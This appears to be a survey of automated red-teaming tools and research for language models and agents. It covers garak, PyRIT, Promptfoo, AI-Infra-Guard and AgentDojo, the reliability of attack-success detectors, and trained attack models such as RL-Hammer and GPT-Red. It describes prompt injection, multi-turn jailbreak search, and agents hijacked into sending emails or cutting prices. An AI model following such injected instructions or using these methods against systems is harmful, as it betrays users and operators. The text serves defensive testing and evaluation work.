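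*garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the same gap. Red teams could use ART on image systems, but to test a language model they had to adapt code published with individual papers. Much of the practical knowledge circulated on Twitter and Discord. These tests were hard to repeat and depended heavily on the tester's skill.

PromptInject, a program Perez and Ribeiro released in 2022, made two kinds of prompt injection attacks repeatable, goal hijacking and prompt leaking. The scanner garak, released in 2023, includes PromptInject's attacks as one of its many attack families.

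### The parts of garak

Leon Derczynski started garak (the Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit) in 2023, and NVIDIA now maintains it. A garak scan passes text through a chain of parts, and a tester can replace any of them without rewriting the others.

The connection to the target, called a generator, takes a prompt and returns the target's reply. The target can be a model on the tester's computer, a commercial service or a complete application with its own filters. It doesn't have to contain a language model, as long as it answers text with text. Scanning a bare model and scanning an application that uses it can give different results, because the application adds its own instructions and may block some prompts before the model receives them.

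The attacks come from probes, each of which produces a list of prompts to test for one kind of weakness. A run may send thousands of prompts. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* reports more than 190 current probes. Some try direct prompt injection, some hide instructions inside other material, and some encode instructions to disguise them. Many are unrelated to injection. For example, one checks whether a model recommends nonexistent software packages, because a criminal could publish malware under the invented name.

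A tester can add a buff between the probe and the target. The buff takes each prompt and returns one or more variations. It may paraphrase, translate or encode the prompt, or change a model setting. Derczynski and colleagues compare this to fuzzing, which tests ordinary software by feeding it many altered inputs until one makes it fail.

In an example on NVIDIA's page, encoded injections worked much better on ChatGPT than on an older, weaker version of GPT-3. A likely reason is that a model can't follow an encoded instruction unless it can decode it.

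Detectors then judge whether each of the target's replies shows the weakness that the probe tests for. The simplest detectors search for telltale words. The detector for invented packages looks up each package name in a public software registry. Garak uses trained classifiers for qualities such as toxicity that a list of words captures badly. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that keyword detectors recognise only the signs their makers anticipated, so a scan can miss attacks that worked.

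A component called the harness runs each probe with the detectors that suit it. A toxicity classifier, for example, could not detect whether a chatbot had revealed its hidden instructions. During the scan, garak logs every prompt, reply and judgement, and keeps a second log of the attacks that appear to have succeeded. It also produces a summary that testers can group by a standard list of risks, such as the Top 10 for language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Within each group, the probes with the highest failure rates come first.

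These failure rates are percentages of replies. garak asks for several replies to each prompt because a model may refuse once and comply the next time. If a probe collects five replies to each of 100 prompts and the detector flags 40 of the 500 replies, the failure rate is 8%. Eight prompts could have worked every time, or 40 could have worked once each. The eight reliable prompts would be much more useful to an attacker, and a tester would have to read the log to find out whether any prompts worked that reliably.

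Most of the probes in the 2024 version sent prompts from a fixed list, which covers only a tiny part of what an attacker might type. Derczynski and colleagues therefore added a probe that holds a conversation. They trained GPT-2 on exchanges in which people had got other models to misbehave, then used it to reply to the target's messages. The probe drew some toxic text from all seven models they tested. A classifier flagged as toxic 1.0% of GPT-3.5's replies and 26.7% of those from OPT 6.7B, an open model released by Meta.

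The training conversations came from a public dataset that developers had also used to make their models safer, so many targets had probably already learned to resist similar attacks. To keep the attacks from becoming outdated, garak can save those that succeed in its own scans and use them to retrain the attacking model.

### The comparison with Nmap and Metasploit

Derczynski and colleagues modelled garak on Nmap, a program security engineers use to find out what is running on a network. Nmap sends packets of data to each machine and analyses what comes back. Garak instead sends prompts to a language model and uses detectors to analyse the replies.

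Derczynski and colleagues also compare garak to Metasploit, a shared collection of working attacks on known software flaws. When someone finds a new flaw, they can add an attack for it, and everyone else can check whether their own systems are affected. garak lets researchers share prompt attacks in the same way. A new attack needs only a new probe, which then works with every target that garak can reach. Derczynski and colleagues add that people should use garak, like Metasploit, only with permission, because either tool can disrupt a live system.

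These tools scan a language model much as Nmap scans a network, but their results are harder to interpret. Machines on a network follow published protocols, so the meaning of a response is usually clear. The same reply from a language model can be a serious failure in one application and harmless in another. A chatbot that reveals its hidden instructions has a security problem if they contain a password, but not if the company publishes them anyway. Derczynski and colleagues even argue that a model with no policy has no security failures, however unpleasant its output.

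For the same reason, they think it would be "pointless" to use garak's results as a benchmark. Testers choose different probes for different purposes, and developers who aimed for a high score could train against the known attacks without making their models safer in general. They intend a scan to show people where to look more closely. That advice is sensible but easy to ignore, because the report gives a percentage for every probe.

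The 2024 paper also lists gaps in garak's coverage. All the probes were in English, and the tool did not cover problems in the wider system, such as weak access controls or a model's ability to run code. NVIDIA has since extended garak towards testing complete applications and added a probe for agents.

### Conversations of several turns

Microsoft's PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool) can automate repeated attempts to get a chatbot to do something it has refused to do. In a typical multi-turn attack, one language model writes a message to the target, and a scorer checks the reply against the tester's goal. If the reply doesn't meet the goal, the attacking model uses it to write the next message. The conversation ends when the scorer reports success or the attack reaches its limit.

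Testers can build their own attacks by combining components of Microsoft's *PyRIT* in a Python program. This makes it more of a toolkit than a ready-made scanner, although it now also includes a scanner for repeatable tests and a graphical interface for exploring a system and reviewing results manually. PyRIT can connect to complete applications as well as models, including through an automated web browser.

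Microsoft's red team built PyRIT for its own use. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how the team used it to move from entirely manual probing to manual work supported by automation. The team made this change partly because there are far too many possible attacks for people to cover by hand, and partly because models' replies vary randomly, and a program can repeat an attack often enough to estimate how likely it is to work.

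In April 2025, Microsoft built PyRIT into its commercial platform for developing AI applications (Microsoft, *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent*, 2025). Developers can run PyRIT's attacks there alongside the platform's existing safety tests.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry group, credits PyRIT with strong support for multi-turn conversations, scoring and record-keeping. However, its *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* also found limitations in tracking a target agent's state and analysing its behaviour over long periods. A scorer that checks only the conversation may receive a polite summary and miss that the agent has already sent a file to a stranger.

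With PyRIT and garak, the tester chooses the attacks and sets up the run. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) contrasts them with an AI agent that takes a goal in ordinary language, then selects the attacks, runs them and writes the report. The agent belongs to Dreadnode, which sells red-teaming software and so has a commercial reason to stress the difference. The difference is still real, because setting up a test takes skill that many companies lack.

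### Tests written for one application

Promptfoo starts from a description of the application under test, so it can check, for example, whether a bank's chatbot will reveal another customer's balance. The bank is probably more worried about that than about the chatbot giving instructions for making malware, which a general scanner might test for.

In Promptfoo, each plugin produces attacks on one kind of weakness. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* counts 157 plugins, in categories including security, legal compliance and harm to a company's brand. A separate component, called a strategy, determines how to deliver the attack. It may leave the plugin's text as it is, encode it or spread it over a conversation. Because the two are separate, ten plugins and five strategies give 50 combinations without anyone writing 50 tests.

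*An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026), by the security company NVISO, describes the rest of the process. A language model writes an attack that fits the application, Promptfoo sends it, and a second model, the grader, reads the reply and decides whether the application passed.

If an attack fails, Promptfoo can use it to write another. According to Promptfoo's *Architecture*, this continues until an attack succeeds or the number of attempts reaches a limit. The search shows whether Promptfoo found a weakness within that limit, but measuring how often a successful attack would work again requires running that same attack repeatedly.

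The grader's verdict depends on its rules. Promptfoo lets developers add rules for each plugin, for instance to explain that a certain kind of answer is acceptable in their business. Promptfoo's *Release Notes* (2026) describe a feature for paying customers that regrades an old scan after the rules have changed, so an unchanged reply can go from a fail to a pass. Since September 2025, the reports have also combined severity, probability and impact into a risk score from 0 to 10, which a company can use to block an application's release automatically.

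Promptfoo advertises that its ordinary evaluations, which check the quality of a model's answers, run entirely on the developer's computer. For red-teaming, however, its architecture page shows the program requesting attacks from Promptfoo's cloud service. A company with a confidential application would want to know what those requests contain.

That service now belongs to OpenAI, which develops some of the models being tested. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was buying Promptfoo, and said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trusted Promptfoo's tools. It planned to build the technology into its platform for business agents and to keep developing the open-source version. The purchase has since gone through, and the code is still available under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change it. Promptfoo can also test models from OpenAI's competitors, so OpenAI has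 an interest in how the models compare. Outsiders can check the open code to see how the program runs a test, but not how the cloud service writes the attacks.

promptmap has a narrower purpose. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), a comparison of 16 products, describes it as a scan of one custom application for prompt injection. The code is free under the GPL-3.0 licence, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share their changes under the same terms. On 9 November 2026, the project had no numbered releases, and nobody had changed its code since the previous December.

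The security company Praetorian makes another tool of this kind, Augustus. AppSec Santa's *AI security tools* groups it with garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo as software for finding weaknesses before an application goes live, rather than software that blocks attacks on a running one.

### Agents and the software around them

Testing an agent's language model would not reveal a known flaw in the server the agent runs on, or malicious code in one of its tools. In *Securing the AI Agent*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) present AI-Infra-Guard, a tool from the Chinese technology company Tencent that examines the agent, its model and the software around them. They argue that each of these needs a different kind of test because each produces a different kind of evidence.

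For servers and other infrastructure, AI-Infra-Guard works like a conventional security scanner. It identifies which programs are running and compares them with more than 1,400 rules about known vulnerabilities. This method is fast and gives the same answer every time. AI software often has irregular version numbers, which cause errors when ordinary scanners check whether a program is old enough to have a particular flaw, so AI-Infra-Guard first converts the numbers to a common form. Its reports separate findings verified by a direct test from those based only on a version number or an inference.

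Rules can't find unknown flaws in the tools that agents use. Many of these tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a model discover what a tool does by reading a description of it. Whoever writes the description can put instructions in it, which makes it another route for indirect prompt injection. AI-Infra-Guard uses a language model to look for mismatches between a tool's description and what its code does. It does much the same for "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent.

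Many of these cases depend on context. Reading a file of passwords may be legitimate for a program that manages settings, but it is suspicious in one that converts images. The skill scanner therefore has a middle category, "suspicious", for packages whose intent is unclear.

A scanner that reads hostile text with a language model is vulnerable to prompt injection. A malicious skill could include an instruction to report the skill as safe, much as the scam page was written to influence an advertisement reviewer. Yang and colleagues treat everything under examination as untrusted. Their skill scanner never runs the skill, can open only the files in the skill's folder, and can use only a short list of tools. These restrictions limit what a successful injection could make the scanner do, but it could still reach the wrong verdict.

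The skill scanner's verdict also depends on which language model it uses, so two companies could run the same version on the same skill and get different answers. Yang and colleagues ran the scanner with nine models and identical instructions. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it caught 96.4% of harmful skills and wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless ones. With GPT 5.5, it caught 99.0% but wrongly flagged 18.7%.

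AI-Infra-Guard tests a finished agent by sending it messages as a user would. It first works out what the agent can do, so that it doesn't, for example, test for misuse of files on an agent that can't open any. It then looks for leaks of private data, misuse of tools, indirect prompt injection and access to things the user isn't allowed to see. Each line of attack starts with simple requests and moves to more elaborate ones only if the agent refuses. It stops at the first confirmed success, since every message to a commercial agent costs money. The report includes the total number of messages so that people can compare the cost of different tests.

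Where possible, AI-Infra-Guard plants a marker so that it can check the outcome without interpreting the agent's reply. For example, to test whether an agent will visit an address that it shouldn't, the tool uses a page that the tester controls and that contains a unique code. If the code appears in the reply, the agent must have fetched the page. In tests for indirect injection, the hidden instruction asks for a particular marker, and a reply that contains it is good evidence that the agent obeyed.

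Yang and colleagues simulate the outside document by including it in a message to the agent. This is easier than setting up a real web page or inbox, but in a real attack the text arrives as the output of a tool, and many developers train their models to trust tool output less than a user's message. An agent that fails the simulated test might therefore resist the real attack.

Access violations are the hardest to confirm. If an agent lists customer orders, the tool has to determine whose orders they are and whether the user was allowed to see them. Yang and colleagues rate the evidence for these findings as subjective, whereas a leaked password or the output of a command is direct evidence that an attack worked.

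AI-Infra-Guard tests the underlying model with jailbreaks. One language model rewrites harmful requests to get past the target's refusals, and another judges the replies. Some of the attacks disguise a request by a fixed rule, which takes very little compute and gives the same result each time. Others search for a conversation that gets the target to comply. When the target refuses, one method goes back to an earlier point in the conversation and tries a different continuation. Another explores several branches at once and pursues the most promising.

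The requests come from 16 datasets with 7,248 prompts in total. Two datasets supply nearly three-quarters of the prompts, so an overall success rate would mostly reflect those two. Comparing models separately on each type of harm would be more informative.

Yang and colleagues believe that no other open-source framework covers this whole range, but the breadth makes AI-Infra-Guard more complex. Its web interface has no login, like some of the unprotected services the tool searches for, so Agent Security Index warns users not to make the interface public.

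### AgentDojo as a benchmark

Companies use these scanners to look for weaknesses in their own systems. AgentDojo, from ETH Zurich, is often listed with them, but researchers use it to compare attacks and defences under the same conditions, which requires everyone to run the same tests.

It simulates environments for an agent, such as an email account or a bank account, and provides tools that work inside them. Each security test combines a legitimate user task with an attacker's goal. The attacker's text sits in material that the agent has to read through a tool to do the task, as in a real indirect injection.

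A test might ask an agent to pay a bill that contains an instruction to send money to an attacker. After the run, ordinary code checks the simulated bank account. If the money went to the attacker, the attack succeeded, regardless of what the agent wrote in its reply. This method needs neither a keyword list nor a judging model, but it works only because the researchers built the simulated environment and know what should have changed. A scanner that tests an unfamiliar application through its chat window usually lacks the access needed for this check.

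The code also checks whether the agent completed the user's task. Without this check, a defence could get a perfect score by making the agent refuse to do anything. Researchers therefore report both the share of tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack, and the share of tests in which the attacker succeeds.

AgentDojo's tasks are the same for everyone, so results are comparable, but a company can learn little from them about its own agent, because that agent's tools, permissions and documents will differ from those in the simulation. Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) argues that tool misuse is the test that matters for agents, and a company can test that properly only with its own agent's tools.

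### Maintainers and releases

All of these projects are free to use, although Agent Security Index reports that Promptfoo's free edition allows only 10,000 probes a month. Some change quickly. On 9 November 2026, garak's newest release was 0.17.1 and PyRIT's was 1.1.0, and both projects have since published newer ones. Scan results should therefore include the tool's version number, because a later version may have different attacks or detectors.

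| Tool | Maintainer | Licence | Latest release | What it tests | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | 0.18.0 | Models and applications, with a large library of attacks | Keyword rules and trained classifiers |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | MIT | 1.2.1 | Models and applications, often over several turns | Scoring components and human review |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | MIT | 0.125.1 (25 October 2026) | One application, from a description of it | A grading model with adjustable rules |
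| AI-Infra-Guard | Tencent | Apache 2.0 | 4.6.9 (5 November 2026) | Agents, their tools, servers and models | Vulnerability rules, planted markers and judging models |
| AgentDojo (benchmark) | ETH Zurich | MIT | 0.1.35 (27 October 2025) | Attacks and defences on simulated agent tasks | The final state of the simulation |

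## How far a scan result can be trusted

The success rates in a scan report depend on whether the detectors judged the replies correctly and on how closely the prompts resemble what a real attacker would send. The detectors are easier to check, because people can read the same replies and compare their own judgments with the detectors'.

### Matching phrases and asking a model

Some phrase-matching detectors look for signs that the attack succeeded, such as a marker that it told the model to print. Others look for signs of refusal and count every other reply as a success. *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) recounts that PyRIT began with both kinds, checking whether the output contained a password or the word "Sorry".

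A leaked password is good evidence by itself that an attack worked, but most phrases are more ambiguous. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) describes a model's reply that it was willing to produce unethical content. The detector treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal and recorded a failed attack. Another detector missed a successful attack because the reply lacked a colon.

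Phrase matching also raises false alarms. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that was asked for fake news and wrote an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla, with a note that it was false. A detector that looks only for refusals counts this as a successful attack.

The alternative is to show the reply to a second language model and ask whether the attack succeeded. This judge can recognise a refusal in any wording, but it makes other mistakes. Song reports that PyRIT's judges sometimes flagged off-topic replies, or harmless ones that sounded dangerous, and missed harmful content surrounded by disclaimers. In one of Brokman and colleagues' cases, the target refused but also gave a harmful answer in the same reply. The judge identified the harmful part but treated any refusal as a failed attack. *A Sentence Relation-Based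 Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) reports that judges also struggled with very short replies, often mistaking a legitimate "yes" or "no" for the effect of an injection.

Some disagreements come from different definitions of success. Wan and colleagues applied eight detectors and judges to the same 1,040 replies from two models and got success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. One classifier rated Llama 3 about twice as vulnerable as Llama 2, partly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Another rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable, though that gap could be due to chance. This second classifier did not count many of Llama 3's fake news stories and reviews as successes, although a human reader judged them harmful. The human reader found little difference between the models.

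### The 2024 comparison

Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu ran four open-source scanners (garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval) against four language models, using about 5,000 prompts. To check the scanners' verdicts, the researchers labelled 1,045 attacks and their replies by hand. They left out replies with an unclear outcome, which probably made the detectors look better than they would in ordinary use.

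garak had the widest variety of attacks, but its detectors, mostly phrase matchers, were wrong about as many as 37% of successful attacks. The model-based judges in PyRIT and Giskard were the most reliable overall. They were not reliable everywhere, since PyRIT's margin of error reached 22.7% for multi-turn attacks on one model.

The 37% is garak's worst result, not its average. For that group of attacks, the researchers had labelled replies from only two of garak's attack families, so the figure is a poor guide to the other detectors. It also comes from a 2024 version of garak.

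### Re-tests and changes to the tools

Some of the same researchers tested a newer version of garak in *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026). They collected about 23,000 replies from three models and compared garak's detectors with a judge based on the language model Grok-4.1. The two disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of replies in six of those categories.

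A third model, GPT-5.2, independently labelled the replies in those 22 categories to estimate which was right. Measured against its labels, garak's detectors were 72% accurate and the Grok judge was 89% accurate. GPT-5.2's labels matched a human's on 93% of a sample of 200 replies, but it could still share some mistakes with the Grok judge, which would make that judge look more accurate than it is. The 72% figure counts both false alarms and misses as errors, so it isn't directly comparable with the 37% from 2024.

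Accuracy varied greatly between categories:

| Attack category in garak | garak's own detectors | Grok-4.1 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Malware generation | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| PromptInject attacks | 79.7% | 91.0% |
| Injection hidden in other text | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| Encoded injection | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| Repeating training data | 88.0% | 79.0% |

Garak's detectors came much closer to the judge's accuracy on the three kinds of prompt injection than on misleading claims or malware. They were more accurate than the judge in four of the 22 categories. Replacing 17 detectors with the judge raised overall accuracy to 89.9%, but replacing all of them gave a slightly lower accuracy of 89.3% and added $5.25 to the cost of a scan.

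Both garak and PyRIT now measure their own errors. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes tests of detectors on replies labelled partly by people and partly by language models. garak also reports an uncertainty range for each success rate. This range accounts for detector errors where someone has measured them. Otherwise the calculation treats the detector as perfect, so the range can be too narrow.

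For PyRIT, Microsoft's red team and outside experts graded several hundred replies by hand. One judge in Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* checks only whether the target refused and counts every other reply as a success. It caught 94% of successful attacks, but 21% of the successes it reported were false. Two other judges checked directly whether the attack had reached its goal. Only 11% and 13% of their reported successes were false, but they caught just 70% and 55% of the real ones. A tester who plans to read every hit would do better with the refusal check, because they can discard false alarms but won't see attacks the judge missed.

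The worst results for model judges come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared four judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels on replies to jailbreaks. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did little better than chance. However, people had labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged, which left out most of the easy refusals. The results therefore apply to difficult cases and don't measure accuracy over a whole scan.

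Difficult cases still matter when an attack makes thousands of attempts and needs only one to succeed, because false alarms add up. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack of this kind had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest after it.

Judges seem to do better when they assess what an agent did. In *VPI-Bench* (2025), they were 91% to 98% accurate on 100 hand-labelled logs of agents under prompt injection. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) relies less on a judge because ordinary code checks what the agent did, as in AgentDojo. A model answers a yes-or-no question only about pieces of free text, such as the body of one email.

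### How detector errors change a success rate

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attempts and 100 succeed. If the detector misses 37% of the successes, it catches 63. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the 900 failures, it adds 18 false alarms. The report then shows 81 hits and a success rate of 8.1% instead of 10%, and more than a fifth of those hits are false.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general formula. If $s$ is the true success rate, $c$ the share of successes that the detector catches and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly flags, the reported rate is on average

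$$r = c\,s + f\,(1 - s).$$

With the same detector, false alarms make up more of the hits as the target gets safer:

| True successes in 1,000 attempts | Caught | False alarms | Reported hits | Share of hits that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 | 18 | 81 | 22% |
| 10 | 6 | 20 | 26 | 76% |
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 100% |

A tester who knows $c$ and $f$ can calculate $s = (r - f)/(c - f)$. For the first row, this gives (0.081 − 0.02)/(0.63 − 0.02), or 10%. But $c$ and $f$ can differ from one target to the next. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both fail half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of errors on the two systems, the measured success rates average 46% for one and 60% for the other.

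Reading the 81 hits would remove the false alarms but not reveal the 37 missed successes, which are among the 919 replies that the detector passed. A random sample of 100 of those replies would contain about four missed successes, so reading such a sample is a quick way to check whether a detector misses many.

Success rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one attack had 392 tries at each request and the other had one. Even a method that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* warns that different choices of attempts, prompts and success criteria can shift a rate by 50 percentage points or more.

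### What a clean scan shows

If an attack had a 1% chance of working each time, 300 independent attempts would all fail only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A tester who sees no success in 300 attempts can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. For any large number of attempts with no success, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is roughly three divided by the number of attempts.

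This calculation assumes that the detector catches every success. If it misses 37% of them, the limit rises to about 1.6%. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, but 300 replies may come from only 30 prompts with ten replies each. If each prompt either always works or never does, those replies amount to only 30 independent tests, and up to about 10% of similar prompts could still work.

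The limit applies only to attacks like those in the scan. In AI 800-3, NIST similarly distinguishes accuracy on an AI benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. The second has a larger margin of error. Even that margin would not cover an attacker who studies one application and writes a prompt unlike any in the scanner's library, so researchers also test defences with adaptive attacks.

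A scan can also come back clean because the prompts never reached the model. Walton (2026), who tests applications for the security company TrustedSec, warns in *LLMHaxor Update* that testers who format messages wrongly may not be testing the part of the system they intended. A login session can also expire during a test, and if the application then returns an error page, a detector that looks for a marker will record a failed attack every time. Sending a few ordinary questions during the scan and reading the answers would expose the problem.

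garak also rates each result against those of other recent models, and a good rating is easy to mistake for a clean scan. garak's *Calibration* notes that a model can get an excellent rating while failing many tests, if the other models failed even more.

### Why public prompts lose value

Developers can train their models against the prompts in an open-source scanner, as Derczynski and colleagues warned. The prompts may also enter training data along with other text from the web. Either way, the model can learn to recognise particular wordings while remaining vulnerable to the same attacks phrased differently. It is then better protected against people who copy published attacks, but its scan result improves more than its security.

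*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that models that screen prompts for harmful content can do much worse on new prompts than on public ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, which did best on 1,300 public prompts, classified 91.0% of them correctly, but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study. The drop could be due to training on the public prompts, or the new prompts could be harder because they hid their purpose in context, while the public ones were openly harmful. Separating the two explanations would require new prompts of the same kind as the public ones.

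Developers have a growing incentive to train against known attacks as more benchmarks test for them. MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, expects developers to increasingly make their systems refuse prompts that look like known jailbreaks (*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, 2026). The group publishes overall results and gives only authorised reviewers and researchers access to the detailed evidence. Keeping test prompts private should make them useful for longer, but it also makes the test harder for outsiders to check.

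### Why scanning is still useful

A scan can prove that a weakness exists even if the success rate it reports is unreliable. Once a tester has read a reply and confirmed that the application revealed a customer's data, the detector's error rate no longer matters for that finding. A scanner can also try thousands of prompts across many kinds of attack, including some the tester would not have thought of.

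Scans are also easy to repeat, which helps because a model can change without any action by the company using it. Derczynski and colleagues point out that developers update models in use, sometimes from one day to the next. A company can run the same scan before and after each update to catch regressions, failures that a change introduces or brings back. If hits rise from 20 to 80 in 1,000 attempts, the increase is far too large to be chance, and someone should read the new hits even if many turn out to be false.

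To compare scans from before and after a model update, the tester should keep the tool version, prompts, detectors and model settings the same. Old public prompts are still useful, because a model that used to refuse them and no longer does has changed. The detector's errors will mostly cancel out if it makes them at the same rate in both scans. They may not if the updated model words its refusals differently, because a phrase matcher could then count many refusals as successful attacks. Saving the replies lets the tester run a different detector on both sets and check whether the increase in successful attacks remains.

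## Attack models that learn from the target's replies

A scanner with a fixed list of prompts sends the same ones to every target, however the target responds. Researchers can instead train a language model to write the attacks. This attack model writes an injection, the target receives it, and a program checks whether the target did what the attacker wanted. Training then makes the attack model more likely to write injections like those that worked. Over many rounds, it can find attacks that are not in any library.

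Tramèr and colleagues thought in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks on image classifiers, but attack models now automate much of that work for language models. A tester can also have a model revise its attack separately for each task, as PyRIT does, but this can take hundreds of queries per task. Training an attack model takes a lot of computation, but the trained model can then write injections for new tasks without starting over.

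The main obstacle is that an attack model learns little when its attacks almost never succeed. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues found in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025) that a standard training method produced an attack model that succeeded about 60% of the time against a small open model, but almost never against commercial or specially defended ones. They adapted the method and called the result RL-Hammer.

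### What the public systems have found

RL-Hammer's code is public. Wen and colleagues tested it on 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which a simulated tool returns text containing an attacker's instruction. An attack succeeded if the target took the attacker's intended action with the right details. The table compares the best prewritten attack with RL-Hammer attack models trained against different targets.

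| Target | Best prewritten attack | Trained against Llama 3.1 8B | Trained against GPT-4o | Trained against the target itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 0% | (same as next column) | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 0% | 56% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 13% | 38% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 72% |

Prewritten attacks almost never succeeded against any of the four commercial models. RL-Hammer did far better, but mainly against the model it had trained on. Training on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, hardly helped it against the commercial ones. An attacker therefore needs to send many queries to the real target, which gives the target's operator a chance to notice.

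Newer models are harder to attack. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, trained an RL-Hammer attack model against GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models. The attack model succeeded on 36% of InjecAgent goals that it had not seen in training. Prewritten attacks never succeeded, and attack models trained against an open OpenAI model, with or without added defences, succeeded at most 6% of the time.

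A low success rate can also mean that the attack model failed to learn. Shilov and colleagues trained one attack model against their own defence and another against an older defence. Against their own defence, the first model succeeded on 3% of goals and the second on 10%. They think the first model succeeded too rarely in training to learn much. Hidden gradients cause a similar problem with image classifiers.

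Two more attack models appeared in early 2026. *Learning to Inject* (2026) presents AutoInject, which performed about as well as RL-Hammer but used fewer queries and needed less access to the target's environment. AutoInject succeeded 21.88% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model trained to resist prompt injection, while prewritten attacks never succeeded.

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) introduced the other attack model in *PISmith* and published its code. PISmith was trained on only 100 question-answering examples, but its attacks also worked on other tasks, such as summarising long documents. Across 13 datasets, it had higher success rates than seven other attacks, including RL-Hammer. None of the eight defences in the study both resisted PISmith and left the target fully useful for ordinary work. A language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, so the success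 rates include the errors such judges usually make.

The datasets came from *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a public platform by the same research group at Pennsylvania State University. The group built it because researchers had tested defences on different data and attacks, and defences that did well in one study often failed in another. The platform has separate modules for datasets, attacks, defences and scoring, so a researcher can add a new defence and run it against every attack. Its injections are designed for goals a criminal might have, such as adding a phishing link or falsely telling the user that a subscription has expired.

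Geng and colleagues found that defences which worked on some tasks failed on others. Attacks were hardest to defend against when the attacker's task matched the user's. For example, if a user asks which restaurant a guide recommends, and an attacker has added a false recommendation to the guide, the model does what the user asked and still gives the attacker's answer. The injected text is ordinary disinformation and contains no instructions, so a defence that looks for foreign instructions does not detect it.

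### OpenAI's private attack models

OpenAI has trained attack models at a much larger scale and keeps them private. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one that targeted the company's browser agent. The attack model could test a draft injection on a simulated agent and read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, and an email in the inbox made it send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

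OpenAI trained the browser agent on such attacks and released the new version to all users. This is adversarial training, as used for image classifiers, except that the attacks come from another model instead of a gradient. OpenAI still described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) presents a stronger successor. OpenAI trained GPT-Red together with models that defended against it, so that each side had to keep improving. The training used as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that criminals cannot use it, although researchers disagree about whether to publish such tools.

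To compare GPT-Red with human testers, OpenAI built an internal copy of an existing indirect prompt injection challenge, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, and the human testers found one in 13%. The announcement does not give the number of attempts made by GPT-Red or the testers, and more attempts can only raise these percentages.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation and then used its attacks on the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and to cancel another customer's order.

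Fixed tests had stopped revealing such weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-5.5 scored 100% on a test with known injections in the output of connected apps. GPT-Red could still break GPT-5.5.

### What the GPT-Red percentages count

OpenAI used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6. The largest model in that family, GPT-5.6 Sol, then failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, averaged over all attempts in test environments that OpenAI had kept out of training.

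The 0.05% covers only direct injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives success rates for indirect injections of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against the mid-sized Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Sol was therefore about 75 times as likely to fail on an indirect attempt as on a direct one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has results for a later model also trained on automated attacks. It includes an outside test by Gray Swan, which used 1,810 attacks selected from the company's prompt injection competitions.

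| Target | Source and type of attack | What the percentage counts | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | GPT-Red, indirect | Scenarios with a successful attack | 84% |
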